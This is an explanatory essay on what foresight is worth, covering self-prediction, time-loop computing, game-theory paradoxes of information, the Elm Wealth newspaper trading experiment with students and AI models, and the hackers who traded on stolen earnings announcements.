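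Hieronymi's distinction seems right, so an agent that foresees a choice still has to make it. Foreseeing the choice doesn't usually provide a reason for it, either. Askell quotes the decision theorist Joyce, who says that reasoning from "I am likely to do this" to "I should do this" is always fallacious. Askell makes an exception for someone like Bob, who may enjoy defying predictions. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-Reference and the Acyclicity of Rational Choice*, proposes a general principle against circular choices, by analogy with the rules that Bertrand Russell and others used to avoid paradoxes in logic.

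Foreseeing a *later* choice is much more useful. White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, points out that Spohn and Levi's argument covers only the decision one is making now. If you know you will say something cruel to your mother on the phone, you have a reason not to call her. Unlike the weather, though, your future behaviour is partly under your control. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, compares two people who each have a 30% chance of running a marathon. One needs to win a place in a lottery, and the other needs to keep training. The second can improve the odds, for example by finding people to train with.

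A foreseen choice can also be evidence about the options. Suppose you foresee that next month, after visiting twenty flats, you will rent the one on the corner. That is a good sign about the flat. But if you skip the visits and rent it because you foresaw renting it, no comparison of flats supports your choice, and you could just as well have foreseen renting a damp one.

### Asking what one would think

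An agent that can foresee consequences could avoid this circle by asking about a plan it will never carry out. It could ask, "If I spent ten years on this problem and wrote down my answer, what would I write?" The agent seems to get the benefit of ten years' thought at once.

Foreseeing the results of its own thinking would remove most of an agent's disadvantage from reasoning slowly. If the mathematician who played thoughtful solitaire could have asked which moves he would write down after a year's work on a deal, he would probably have won most of the winnable games he lost. In the bell-curve model, an agent that checks ten plans a minute could check 12 million in ten years of full-time work (about 20,000 hours), and the best would be worth about 5.3 on average. By asking which plan it would choose after those ten years, the agent could have that plan almost immediately. Otherwise, it would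 settle for the first plan worth at least 1.94.

The agent could then ask what it would write if it read the first set of notes and worked for another ten years. A hundred such questions would give it the results of a thousand years of work, although it would never live that long. Each ten-year stretch could build only on what the agent could fit into its notes and absorb when it read them again.

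Several limits would remain:

- **The agent has to think of asking.** This takes less imagination than finding the answer, because "What would I do about this after ten years' thought?" suits almost any problem. But it has to notice that there is a problem. The students who thought that they had found nearly all the good parking ideas would have seen little reason to ask.
- **The answer is only as good as the agent's future thinking.** Ten years may not be enough for a poor mathematician to prove a hard theorem. The figure of 5.3 is also too optimistic for people like Gettys's students, whose later ideas mostly resembled their first ones. They might do better to ask what they would learn by studying, running experiments or hiring experts.
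- **The agent needs time to read the answer.** At 250 words a minute, someone with eight seconds before an earthquake can read about 33 words. They should ask for a single instruction, and they won't have time to check it.
- **The agent must be able to carry out the plan it asks about.** If it would give up after a month, it will foresee a month's work and an apology. If it would die in tomorrow's earthquake, it will foresee no notes at all, unless the plan begins with leaving town. Asking what a computer would print after running for 38,000 years is no use if the computer would break down first.

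Foreseeing consequences could therefore replace a lot of thinking, but only thinking the agent could have done itself or arranged for others to do.

An agent that can foresee only its actual future faces a further problem if it reads today the notes it will write over the next ten years. Once it has read them, it has little reason to spend those years working out what they already contain. It might keep them and copy them out when the time comes. This is consistent, but it would be equally consistent if the notes were nonsense. Aaronson, Bavarian and Gueltrini (2016), in *Computability Theory of Closed Timelike Curves*, describe a similar case, in which a time traveller dictates Shakespeare's plays to Shakespeare, who writes them down for posterity, so the plays exist although nobody composed them.

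Feeney holds that people could never foresee their own future creative work. The Shakespeare story shows that consistency alone doesn't rule this out, but consistency doesn't guarantee that the work will be any good either. To avoid receiving nonsense, the agent needs some way to make wrong answers inconsistent.

### Computers that receive messages from their own future

Computer scientists have found a way to do this in theory, using *closed timelike curves*, paths through space and time that lead back into their own past. Some solutions to Einstein's equations contain such paths, but nobody knows whether the paths can exist.

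In *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent*, Aaronson and Watrous (2008) allow a computer with such a path to do only a short computation inside the loop, so any extra power has to come from the requirement of consistency. They give two objections to letting the computer run for any length of time and send the answer back to the start. Someone who received the answer could go back and change the question, which could create a contradiction. And a computation that lasts 10<sup>1000</sup> years would still be impractical even if its answer arrived before it started.

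They use a rule the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1991. The message a computer receives from the future must match the one it later sends, or, if no single message can do this, the probabilities of receiving each message must match the probabilities of sending it. Suppose a computer behaves like Bob, sending 1 if it receives 0, and 0 if it receives 1. Neither message can match, but if the computer receives each with probability 1/2, it also sends each with probability 1/2. Every loop with a finite number of possible messages has at least one consistent set of probabilities.

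Now suppose a computer has to open a lock that has ten possible combinations, 0 to 9:

1. It receives a number from the future.
2. It tries that number on the lock.
3. If the lock opens, it sends the same number back. If not, it sends the next number up, or 0 if it tried 9.

Suppose only 7 opens the lock. A computer that received 3 would send 4 back, so 3 can't be the message. The same goes for every other number except 7, so 7 arrives from the future, although nobody has searched for it. If no number opens the lock, the only consistent outcome is that all ten are equally likely to arrive. The computer tries the one it gets, fails, and concludes that no combination works.

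The method still takes only one try if the lock has 30 digits. It works for any problem where a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, including the version of Tetris in which the player knows every piece in advance. The computer resembles the agent with the boxes, except that it would overturn every wrong answer, so only a right answer can arrive.

A computer could learn from even a one-bit message whether a six-digit lock has a working combination. The computer receives "yes" or "no" and tries one combination at random. If the lock opens, it sends "yes". If not, it sends "no" with probability one in a billion, and otherwise passes on the message it received. If one of the million combinations works, a "no" is about a thousand times as likely to become a "yes" as a "yes" is to become a "no", so the computer receives "yes" about 99.9% of the time. If none works, it can only receive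 "no".

The loop also helps with problems whose answers are hard to check, such as whether White can force a win from a given position in Go. Each message now contains one stage of a long computation and a provisional answer. The computer carries out one step and sends back the next stage with the same provisional answer. When it reaches the final stage, it sends back the first stage with the real answer in place of the provisional one.

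Suppose the computation has three stages and the correct answer is "yes". A message with "no" attached moves through the stages to the end, where the computer changes the answer to "yes" and starts again. After that, the messages cycle through the three stages with "yes" attached and never return to "no". The only consistent outcome is that the computer receives one of the three "yes" messages, each with probability 1/3, so it has the right answer after a single step.

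The number of stages can be enormous, but each message has to describe everything in the computation's memory, so the memory must stay fairly small. Aaronson and Watrous proved that computers with such loops can efficiently solve exactly the problems in *PSPACE*. These are the yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. They include all the NP-complete problems and, most experts believe, many harder ones. A quantum computer with a loop could efficiently solve no more problems than an ordinary computer with one.

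Aaronson and colleagues later removed the limit on the size of the messages. The computer could then solve the *halting problem*, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop. No ordinary computer can do this for every program, even with unlimited time and memory.

In this method, each message is a record of the program's first few steps. The computer replaces any incorrect record with an empty one. If a correct record shows the program stopping, the computer sends it back unchanged. If the program is still running at the end of a correct record, the computer either adds one more step or starts over with an empty record, with equal probability.

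If the program eventually stops, the only consistent message is the record that shows it stopping. If the program runs forever, the computer receives an empty record with probability 1/2, a one-step record with probability 1/4, a two-step record with probability 1/8, and so on. Either way, one record is enough to tell whether the program stops. With unlimited messages, such computers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer could solve if it could look up whether any given program eventually stops.

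Even this computer may need a very long time to read its message. If the program stops, the record is as long as the program's run, and there is no general way to work out in advance how long that might be. Some loops have no consistent outcome once messages can be of any length. For example, if a computer always adds 1 to the number it receives, the number it sends back can never equal the one it received, and no set of probabilities over numbers stays the same either. Aaronson and colleagues consider only loops that have a consistent outcome.

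These results depend on Deutsch's rule. Computers with loops would probably be less powerful under a rival rule proposed by Seth Lloyd and others. A loop might also satisfy Deutsch's rule in an unhelpful way, for instance if the computer never turns on. Similarly, an agent that planned to send itself ten years of notes might receive a blank page, give up, and send the blank page back ten years later.

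## When does foresight stop paying because others react?

A lone planner who gains foresight can still carry out its old plan and get the old result, because something like the weather doesn't react to its foresight. Free information therefore can't hurt it. But foresight can hurt an agent among other people, because if they learn that the agent has it, they may change their own plans, and the agent's old plan may then turn out worse than before.

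Theorists have no general formula for the value of foresight when others react. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) develops a measure of the value of information for a single decision maker and suggests that extending it to several may be the most important open question. Simple games can still show what can go wrong.

### Foresight in a game of Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each must swerve or go straight. *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games* (Brams and Kilgour, 2017) ranks the results for each driver from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

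| | Carl swerves | Carl goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth swerves | Ruth 3, Carl 3 | Ruth 2, Carl 4 |
| Ruth goes straight | Ruth 4, Carl 2 | Ruth 1, Carl 1 |

Suppose these ranks are also payoffs. If neither driver has foresight and each swerves half the time, both average 2.5, and neither can do better by changing.

Now suppose Ruth can foresee Carl's choice, and Carl knows it. If he swerves, she will go straight and he will get 2. If he goes straight, she will swerve to avoid a crash and he will get 4. So he goes straight, and Ruth gets 2. The political scientist Steven Brams calls this the paradox of omniscience in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*. Brams finds it in six of the 78 different games in which two players each have two choices and neither ranks any two results equally.

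In ordinary Chicken, a driver who wants to force the other to swerve might rip off the steering wheel in full view. Carl doesn't need to, because Ruth will see his decision before she makes hers. She can't protect herself by promising to ignore what she foresees, because once she knows that he will go straight, swerving gets her 2 and keeping her promise gets her 1.

*Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) reports that extra information can hurt a player even in games with only one equilibrium (a set of choices that no player would want to change alone) both before and after the player gets it. The harm therefore doesn't depend on having several equilibria, as in Ruth and Carl's game, where Ruth could have ended up with 2 even without foresight because "Carl always goes straight and Ruth always swerves" is already stable.

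To escape the paradox, Brams changes the rules so that players can keep switching their choices after the first move, which lets both drivers settle on swerving. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, replies that the paradox has no resolution in "normal games". Ruth and Carl each choose only once, so Brams's solution wouldn't help Ruth.

### Keeping foresight secret

Ruth does worse because Carl knows she has foresight. If he doesn't suspect it, he still swerves half the time. She then goes straight when he swerves and swerves when he goes straight, so her average payoff is (4 + 2)/2 = 3. Her foresight is therefore worth 0.5 if it is secret and −0.5 if Carl knows about it.

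Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, argued that the paradox that information can hurt a player arises from comparing two different games, one in which the others know about the player's information and one in which there is nothing to know. His general proof shows that if both cases are part of one larger game and only the player's own information improves, the player can't end up worse off in equilibrium.

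Carl doesn't have to be sure that Ruth has foresight, though. If she does, going straight gets him 4 instead of 2. If she doesn't, at worst she also goes straight and he gets 1 instead of 2. So if he thinks the chance that she has foresight is q, he should go straight whenever 2q > 1 − q, or q > 1/3. Ruth then gets only 2, even if she has no foresight.

Using foresight also reveals it to others. Ruth always does the opposite of the other driver, which someone without foresight would do only half the time. Each encounter therefore doubles the odds that other drivers should give to her having foresight. If they start out thinking there is a 1% chance and hear about every encounter, they will put the chance above one third after six encounters. By then she has gained 3 points in total, and she loses them over the next six encounters. To keep her advantage longer, she would sometimes have to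 act against what she foresees.

### When it helps to be known for foresight

Sometimes an agent does better if others know about its foresight. Suppose a trader can send sound or shoddy goods, and a buyer must decide whether to pay before seeing them. Brams and Kilgour analyse a game whose payoffs fit this case.

| | Buyer pays | Buyer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Sound goods | Trader 3, buyer 4 | Trader 1, buyer 2 |
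| Shoddy goods | Trader 4, buyer 1 | Trader 2, buyer 3 |

If the buyer has no foresight, the trader does better by sending shoddy goods whatever the buyer does, so the buyer refuses, and the trader gets 2 and the buyer 3. If the trader knows that the buyer can foresee what is in the crate, sending sound goods is the only way to get paid, and the trader gets 3 and the buyer 4. If the buyer's foresight is imperfect and is right with probability p, the trader averages 3p + (1 − p) with sound goods and 2p + 4(1 − p) with shoddy ones, so the trader still does better by sending sound goods when p is above 75%.

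Ruth's best reply to aggression is to give way, which rewards Carl for it, whereas the buyer's best reply to cheating is to refuse, which punishes the trader. Brams and Kilgour apply similar reasoning to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. If the United States would rather have tolerated the Soviet missiles than risk war by bombing them, American foresight would have encouraged the Soviet Union to keep them in Cuba. Brams and Kilgour think that the United States would have preferred to bomb them, so the Soviet Union did better to withdraw if it expected the Americans to predict its choice. They assigned these preferences after the event, partly from what the Kennedys said and wrote, so the case illustrates the theory but doesn't test it.

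*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) considers a player who can give up some payoff to simulate the other. If the player doesn't have to give anything up, the simulated player in effect chooses first, as Carl did. Depending on the game, simulation can help either player while harming the other, or harm both.

Other people may also respond to foresight by avoiding risks. Few people would play poker for money against someone who could see their cards. In one game in *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020), a player can buy a chance of learning the opponent's move. When this information gets cheaper, the opponent chooses a safe option more often, and the buyer's average result falls.

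### How early news can destroy insurance

Foresight can do harm even when nobody is trying to outwit anyone. Suppose one farmer has a field in a valley and another has a field on a hill. In a dry year, the valley yields 100 sacks of grain and the hill yields nothing. In a wet year, the yields are reversed. Dry and wet years are equally likely. The farmers dislike risk, so each values a harvest of x sacks at √x.

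A farmer who relies on one field has an expected value of 0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √0 = 5, which is as good as a guaranteed harvest of 25 sacks. If the two farmers agree in advance to split their harvests equally, each gets 50 sacks every year.

Now suppose both farmers hear a perfect forecast before they agree to share. If the year will be dry, the valley farmer has no reason to share, and the hill farmer has nothing to offer in return. Over the years, each is back to the equivalent of 25 sacks, so each would give up to 25 sacks a year to keep the forecaster quiet until they had signed. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed that people who dislike risk would pay an outsider not to reveal the future before they could trade. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect.

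A forecast is more useful if the farmers can act on it. Suppose a farmer who foresees a bad year can plant a hardy crop that yields 36 sacks. The table shows the certain harvest that would be equally good for each farmer.

| | No hardy crop | Hardy crop available |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement to share, no forecast | 50 | 50 |
| Forecast before any agreement | 25 | 64 |
| Agreement to share, then forecast | 50 | 68 |

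With the hardy crop, an early forecast does more good than harm, but the farmers still do best if they agree to share before they hear it. *The Two Faces of Information* models both effects in a whole economy. Public information helps people protect themselves but makes it harder to trade risks, and the harm can outweigh the benefit even when the information is free and precise.

### Private gain and social value

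Hirshleifer also showed that foresight can make one person rich without benefiting society. In his example, each person will have 200 units of corn next year if conditions are good and 80 if they are bad. People can trade claims to corn that pay out in only one of the two cases.

Suppose only one person knows that the year will be good. That person can sell a claim to 80 units of corn, deliverable only in a bad year, and use the money to buy 133 more units of good-year corn. They end up with 333 units instead of 200, and the extra corn comes from the people they traded with. If everyone knew, nobody would buy the worthless claim, and each person would have 200 units, the same as without the forecast.

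Hirshleifer then lets people invest. Each person can give up one unit of corn now to grow 2.5 more next year, but has to choose whether it will grow in good conditions or in bad ones. Claims to bad-year corn sell for more because corn would be scarcer in a bad year. Someone who secretly knows conditions will be good should still invest in bad-year corn, and sell the claims before anyone finds out they are worthless. If the forecast were public, everyone would invest in corn that would grow.

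Foresight is therefore useful to society here only if it spreads. The private gain is still much larger than any one person's share of the public benefit, so people may spend too much trying to learn things first. Their trading partners can protect themselves by offering worse prices, as market makers did when hackers traded on stolen company announcements.

### Players who look further ahead

People often predict how others will respond by reasoning it through. Mirrokni, Thain and Vetta (2018), in *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing*, studied what happens when all players look k moves ahead. Short-sighted players (k = 1) consider only the immediate effect of their own move, while players with k = 2 also consider the next player's reply. The table shows how good the joint result is in games with n players.

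| Game | Short-sighted players | Players who look further ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Auctions for advertising slots | Can be arbitrarily bad | With k = 2, the best possible if players assume the worst reply, and within a constant factor of it if they assume an average one |
| Two firms choosing how much to produce (Cournot) | Baseline | With k = 2, output is 12.5% higher and the total benefit to firms and customers 5.5% higher; for very large k, 10.9% and 4.9% |
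| Sharing the cost of a route (Shapley network design) | Can cost n times the minimum | Costs at most n/k times the minimum |
| Choosing routes on congested roads | Within a constant factor of the best | Also within a constant factor, at most about 10.5 in equilibrium with k = 2 |
| Valid-utility games | Can be very poor | Can be worse than the best by a factor of at least ½√n |
| Basic-utility games | Within a constant factor of the best | Can be arbitrarily bad with k = 2 |

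Looking ahead can help people cooperate without an agreement. Suppose ten neighbours share a £100 coach, so each pays £10. A £12 minibus could carry them all, but a short-sighted neighbour won't switch first because that would mean paying £12 alone. A neighbour who looks one reply ahead sees that someone else would then join and bring the price down to £6 each, so they switch and the rest follow.

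Utility games model people sharing resources. In a basic-utility game, each player earns exactly what they add to the total. Mirrokni and colleagues give an example with two players who each choose B, T or G. If the best possible total is set at 100, a player acting alone would produce 6 with B, 91 with T and 95 with G. The table shows what the two produce together.

| | B | T | G |
|---|---|---|---|
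| B | 12 | 97 | 96 |
| T | 97 | 98 | 99 |
| G | 96 | 99 | 100 |

Short-sighted players keep switching to whatever raises the total, and end up at 100. A player who looks one reply ahead expects that if she chooses B, the other will reply with T, leaving her 97 − 91 = 6. If she chooses T, she expects the reply G, which would leave her 99 − 95 = 4. Choosing G would leave her 5, so she chooses B. The other player reasons the same way, and together they produce only 12.

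Both players predicted wrongly, because each expected a short-sighted reply from someone who was also looking ahead. A player who correctly predicted that the other would choose B would earn 97 − 6 = 91 by choosing T. The bad result also depends on players caring only about what they earn after the reply. If they also count what they earn before it, the joint result in basic-utility games is much better.

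Correct predictions can lead to odd choices too. *The Curse of Ties in Congestion Games with Limited Lookahead* (Groenland and Schäfer, 2018) describes two travellers who can take the metro or share a single bike, which is slower with two people on it. After the bike ride, they can walk a short route or a longer one. The second traveller is sometimes indifferent between the metro and the bike. Suppose he would join the first traveller on the bike only if she plans to take the short walk. She should then choose the long walk to avoid a passenger. Groenland and Schäfer found that in simple road networks without such ties, looking further ahead doesn't change the worst possible joint result.

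### When everyone has the same foresight

Foresight gives no advantage in a contest if everyone has the same foresight. Suppose ten people want the same flat, which is worth 100 to whoever calls the landlord first. Without foresight, each has a one in ten chance, worth 10. If only one of them foresees when the advertisement will appear, she gets the flat and is 90 better off than she was with that chance. If all ten foresee it, each still has a one in ten chance, and if each paid 5 for the forecast, each is 5 worse off on average.

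Foresight can keep its full value when everyone has it. Suppose a storm will do 100 worth of damage to each of ten houses unless the owner spends 10 on shutters. An owner who foresees the storm saves 90, even if the other nine foresee it too. *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) describes a general class of situations in which everyone benefits from more information.

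Competitors can even end up worse off when they all look ahead. Suppose two firms have no costs, and the price of their product is 100 minus the total they produce. If both are short-sighted, each produces 33.3 and earns 1,111. If only one considers how the other will respond, it produces 50 and earns 1,250, while the other cuts back to 25 and earns 625. If both look ahead, each produces 50 in the hope that the other will cut back, and the price falls to zero. In a more realistic version where firms count their earnings on every turn, each produces 37.5 and earns 938, which is still less than short-sighted firms earn, though customers benefit from the lower price.

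Sometimes rivals can't all foresee one another's moves. A goalkeeper who foresees a penalty kick will dive the right way, but a kicker who foresees the dive will aim for the other side. They can't both foresee what will happen, because one of them would always change it. Two drivers in a game of Chicken could both foresee that one will swerve and the other will go straight, but their foresight wouldn't determine which of them swerves.

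Many problems are only partly competitive, so foresight keeps some of its value when others have it too. If only one family foresees a hurricane, it can leave on empty roads. If the whole city foresees it, the roads may jam, but everyone can still board up their windows. Insurers will also know about the storm, so homeowners who want coverage have to buy it before the forecast arrives.

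## What happened when people and AI systems were given real foresight?

Experimenters can give people foresight by setting a game in the past. A player who trades at Monday's closing prices after reading Wednesday's paper knows what will happen on Tuesday. Criminals have obtained foresight by stealing company news before its publication. Programmers can give an AI agent an exact copy of its surroundings, where it can try out a move before making it. In each case we can compare what the foresight could have been worth with what the people or programs gained from it.

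### Trading on tomorrow's front page

The writer and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb predicted that an investor who received the next day's news 24 hours early would go bust in less than a year. In November 2023, Elm Wealth, the investment firm run by Victor Haghani and James White, tested a version of this on 118 young adults, nearly all graduate students in finance or business. *When a Crystal Ball Isn’t Enough to Make You Rich* (2024) describes the game. Each player got $50, 45 minutes, and 15 front pages of the *Wall Street Journal*, one from each year from 2008 to 2022. The firm blacked out anything that revealed how stock and bond prices had moved.

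Each day, players could bet on a rise or fall in US stocks, 30-year US government bonds, or both, or they could choose not to bet. They could bet up to 50 times their money in each market. At that limit, a 1% move in a player's favor adds 50% to their money, and a 2% move against them loses all of it. Players kept whatever they had at the end, up to $100.

The players gained 3.2% on average. About 45% of them lost money, 16% went bust, and 20% reached the $100 limit. Under the rules, the firm didn't collect the money that some players ended up owing. If it had collected these debts, up to a quarter of each player's original stake, the average gain would have been zero.

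| Who played | Bets in the right direction | Final money, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|
| 118 paid players | 51.5% | 1.03 (average) |
| About 1,500 website visitors, for fun | – | 0.7 (median) |
| Five expert traders | 63% | 2.3 (average) |
| A simple rule for reading the news | 58% for stocks, 64% for bonds | 2.4 |
| Six website visitors who had learned the prices | 100% | 70,575 |

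Unlike the students who missed most of the good ideas for campus parking, the players needed little imagination, because all their options were on the screen. They had difficulty working out how prices would respond to the news. A report of weak job growth can push stocks down because the economy is slowing, or up because the central bank may cut interest rates. The price at Monday's close also reflects what traders already expect, so a player has to judge how much Tuesday's news will surprise them. Several players said the pages would have been more useful if they had known what traders were worried about at the time.

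The failure was therefore partly due to the foresight itself, which covered the news but not the prices, so even an ideal reasoner might have got some bets wrong. But the pages contained more useful information than the students found in them, since all five expert traders made money. These traders included the founder of a leading hedge fund and the head of trading at a large American bank. The simple rule did about as well. For stocks, it counted a stronger economy, lower inflation, higher energy prices, a stronger euro or looser central bank policy as good news, and the opposite developments as bad news. It bet on whichever side had more items and skipped days when the two were equal. Elm Wealth presents this rule in its analysis of the results, so some of the rule's success may be due to hindsight.

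The six website visitors at the bottom of the table played the game repeatedly, noted how prices moved each day, and then made the largest possible bet in the right direction every time. A follow-up by Bell, Haghani and White (2026), *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?*, lists the 15 days' price moves that produced the visitors' 70,575-fold gain. On the best day, stocks fell 3.51% and bonds rose 2.74%, and betting the maximum on both moves turned each dollar into $4.13. Over all 15 days, the visitors' money grew by an average factor of about 2.1 a day.

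These visitors had the same options as everyone else and needed no special skill in finance. They had foresight of consequences, since they knew exactly what every bet would earn, while the students had foresight of circumstances and had to work out the rest themselves. The comparison exaggerates what such foresight would earn in a real market, though. Players start with a nominal $1 million, so by the last day these visitors were betting more than a trillion dollars, which would have moved real prices enormously.

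### How much to bet

A trader who knows which way prices will probably move still has to decide how much to risk. Suppose the trader is right 60% of the time, and each bet doubles the stake if the trader is right and loses it otherwise. Each dollar staked returns $1.20 on average, so a trader who cares only about average wealth should stake everything every time. After 30 bets, the trader's average wealth would be 237 times the starting amount. But the trader would end with nothing unless all 30 bets won, which happens about once in 4.5 million attempts.

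In 1956, John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how to make money grow as fast as possible over a long series of bets. If you stake a fraction f of your money, a win multiplies it by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. If you win with probability p, the average growth rate is:

p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

The expected logarithm of wealth is largest when p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), which gives f = 2p − 1. Someone who is right 60% of the time should therefore stake 20% of their money. Kelly's rule maximises expected value for an agent that values wealth x at ln(x), so losing half its money is as bad as doubling it is good.

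The table shows what an agent that starts with 1 will typically have after 30 bets, the number of separate bets available in the newspaper game.

| Chance of being right | Kelly stake | Result with the Kelly stake | Result when staking half each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51.5% | 3% | 1.01 | 0.02 |
| 55% | 10% | 1.16 | 0.07 |
| 60% | 20% | 1.83 | 0.36 |
| 63% | 26% | 2.79 | 0.97 |
| 77% | 54% | 101 | 98 |

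An agent that is right 60% of the time has valuable foresight, but it will typically lose almost two-thirds of its money if it bets half of what it has each time. The better its foresight, the more it can safely bet, so a small improvement in accuracy can greatly increase its final wealth.

In the newspaper game, the amount a bet puts at risk depends on how much prices usually move. Elm Wealth assumes typical moves of 1.75% for stocks and 1.25% for bonds on the days used in the game. A player who expects to be right 55% of the time should risk about 10% of their money on a typical move, which means betting about 6 times their money on stocks (10% ÷ 1.75%) or 8 times on bonds (10% ÷ 1.25%).

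The students were right about bonds 56.2% of the time, which justified betting about 10 times their money, and that was their average bet. They were right about stocks only 48.2% of the time, so they should not have bet on them. But they bet an average of 13 times their money on stocks, and made 40% more bets on stocks than on bonds.

Some bets were much larger than these averages. On about 30% of the days they traded, players bet more than 20 times their money in total. On 17 occasions they bet 100 times their money, which gave them close to a 50% chance of losing everything. Players also didn't bet more when they were more likely to be right. On eight of the 30 possible bets, about two-thirds of the players who placed one got the direction right, but they staked no more on those eight than on the others.

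Elm Wealth calculates that if the students had made the same guesses but always bet 6 times their money on stocks and 8 times on bonds, none would have gone bust and the average gain would have been 10%. Only 4% would have lost more than half their money, compared with about 28% in the actual game.

The firm's own figures suggest that interpreting the news mattered at least as much to the experts' success as the size of their bets, which the firm considers the main reason. The experts skipped about a third of the opportunities and bet heavily when they felt confident. But sensible bet sizes would have raised the students' average gain only to 10%, far below the experts' 130%. To match the experts, the students would also have needed to guess better, or at least to know which guesses to trust.

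The foresight was worth a modest amount even to a skilled reader. Elm Wealth estimates that a cautious investor who expects to be right about 60% of the time should pay at most 21% of their wealth to see all 15 front pages. Someone who is right only 51.5% of the time should pay almost nothing.

The stakes may have affected the students' behaviour. Someone who has just received $50 may reasonably take risks with it that they wouldn't take with their savings. The website visitors, who had no money at stake, did even worse, and 36% of them went bust. The students' 2,067 bets are also a smaller sample than they appear, because they were all placed on the same 15 days. A few days with surprising price moves could have lowered everyone's score. The five experts played unsupervised and had worked in markets during many of the years in the game, so they may have remembered some of the days.

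### The same newspapers for AI models

In 2026, Bell and colleagues gave the game to four AI models. They told each model to play as a typical wealthy, middle-aged American investor whose only financial wealth was the $1 million it started with. Each model played ten rounds, first in its basic version and then, except for Grok, in a version that reasons for longer. Finally, the models read *The Missing Billionaires*, Haghani and White's book on bet sizing, and played again.

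| Model | Basic version: bets right | Final wealth | Longer reasoning: bets right | Final wealth | Final wealth after reading the book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 60.7% | $2.59m | 67.9% | $3.34m | $1.37m |
| ChatGPT | 54.3% | $1.47m | 62.6% | $2.76m | $1.20m |
| Grok | 48.8% | $0.97m | – | – | $1.12m |
| Gemini | 42.3% | $0.49m | 55.3% | $0.53m | $1.30m |

All three models that reasoned for longer guessed better, by 7 to 13 percentage points. The front pages hadn't changed, so the models got more out of the same foresight. Claude's 67.9% was higher than the experts' 63%.

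The version of Gemini that reasoned for longer was right on 55.3% of its bets and gained 8.3% on an average day, yet it lost almost half its money because it bet too much. Its daily returns had a standard deviation of 53.3%, so it often gained or lost about half its money in a day. If you have $100, gain 50% and then lose 50%, you end up with $75, even though your average daily return is zero.

By a common approximation, such swings reduce the daily growth rate over many days to the average daily return minus half the variance (the square of the standard deviation). For Gemini, that is 0.083 − 0.533²/2 = −0.059, or a loss of about 6% a day, which compounds to a typical loss of about 60% over 15 days. If Gemini had halved every bet, its average daily return would also have halved, but the variance would have fallen by three-quarters. By the same approximation, it would have ended with a profit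 of about 9%. If it had cut its bets by 70%, the profit would have been about 20%.

After reading the book, Gemini cut its average bets from about 15 times its money on stocks and 18 times on bonds to between 3 and 4 times on each. It then made a 30% profit, although its guesses were hardly more accurate than before.

All four models knew Kelly's rule. They used it to give excellent answers when Bell and colleagues asked them how to bet on a biased coin, but they didn't apply it to stocks and bonds. A reasoner can evidently have useful foresight and know the right method for exploiting it, yet fail to apply that method.

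The largest doubt about these results is that the models may have remembered how markets moved on some of the days, since they had learned from text about the years in the game. Bell and colleagues told them to use only general knowledge and reasoning, and checked the written reasoning of every model except Grok for signs of cheating. That check wouldn't catch a memory that influenced a model's judgement without appearing in its written reasoning.

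The bets give mixed evidence on whether the models remembered the days they were betting on. On a day when stocks rose 2.7%, the basic versions of Claude, Gemini and Grok all bet on a fall, staking an average of 11 to 15 times their money, so they clearly didn't remember that day. But Claude made its largest average bets in both markets on the day both moved most, and got both directions right. Without those bets, its basic version would have finished with about $1.3 million instead of $2.59 million. Its success that day could be good judgement, memory or luck. Playing ten rounds doesn't settle which, because every round used the same days and the models tended to play them in similar ways. Stronger models have since replaced all the models tested.

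The experimenters manage investments and wrote the bet-sizing book that the models read, so they also had an interest in finding that bet sizing is crucial and that their book helps. The book did save Gemini from its losses, but it reduced Claude's final wealth by more than half, which is an improvement only for an investor who strongly dislikes risk. Bell and colleagues themselves think that Claude and ChatGPT may have become too cautious.

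### Traders who bought stolen news

Between 2010 and 2015, a group of hackers gave traders early access to American companies' earnings announcements. Companies usually send these to a newswire service a few hours before publication. The hackers broke into three of the largest services, copied the announcements, and sold them for a fee or a share of the profits. According to the SEC (2015), the US financial markets regulator, the hackers and traders together made more than $100 million.

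In one case from April 2013, the medical company Edwards Lifesciences sent its announcement to a newswire at 11:39 a.m., and the public saw it at 4:01 p.m. Earnings per share had more than doubled, but the company had lowered its forecast for the next quarter. The traders decided that the forecast mattered more and started betting on a fall in the share price less than an hour after the company sent the file. The price then dropped from $82.81 to $64.60. A complaint by the SEC (2016) lists the trades, which made about $1.4 million for just three of the firms involved.

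The traders often had little time. Some announcements sat on the newswires' computers for days, others for minutes. In May 2013, one company's announcement was available for only 36 minutes. Traders began betting against the company within the first ten and made $511,000.

The traders also had far more news than they could use. The hackers stole more than 100,000 press releases, most of which probably had no effect on any share price. In *Knowing the Future Isn't That Helpful*, the financial columnist Matt Levine (2019) asks how a trader should react to learning, say, that the oldest member of a company's board is retiring. He describes the traders' position as "being a regular stock trader, only on the very easy setting."

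Xie (2020), in *The signal quality of earnings announcements*, examined which announcements the traders chose by comparing 1,029 that they traded on with 10,100 others that the same newswires published on the same days. The traders used only 9.25% of the announcements available to them.

The traders chose their trades sensibly. Levine quotes Xie's finding that they were 40% more likely to trade when a company's earnings and revenue both surprised analysts in the same direction. They were less likely to trade when analysts disagreed more about what to expect, because they couldn't easily tell what would count as a surprise. Akey, Grégoire and Martineau (2022) used machine learning to measure the tone of each announcement, and found that the traders responded to the wording as well as the figures. In their lecture slides on the study, *Price Revelation from Insider Trades* (2026), they add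 that the traders preferred large companies with many analysts following them and low trading costs.

Even so, the traders were often wrong. Levine reports that the SEC put their success rate at 77%. Only 31% of their trades involved announcements that produced the top tenth of price rises or the top tenth of falls, compared with the 20% expected from choosing at random. The shares they traded moved by 5.15% on average, compared with 11.3% for those with the largest moves.

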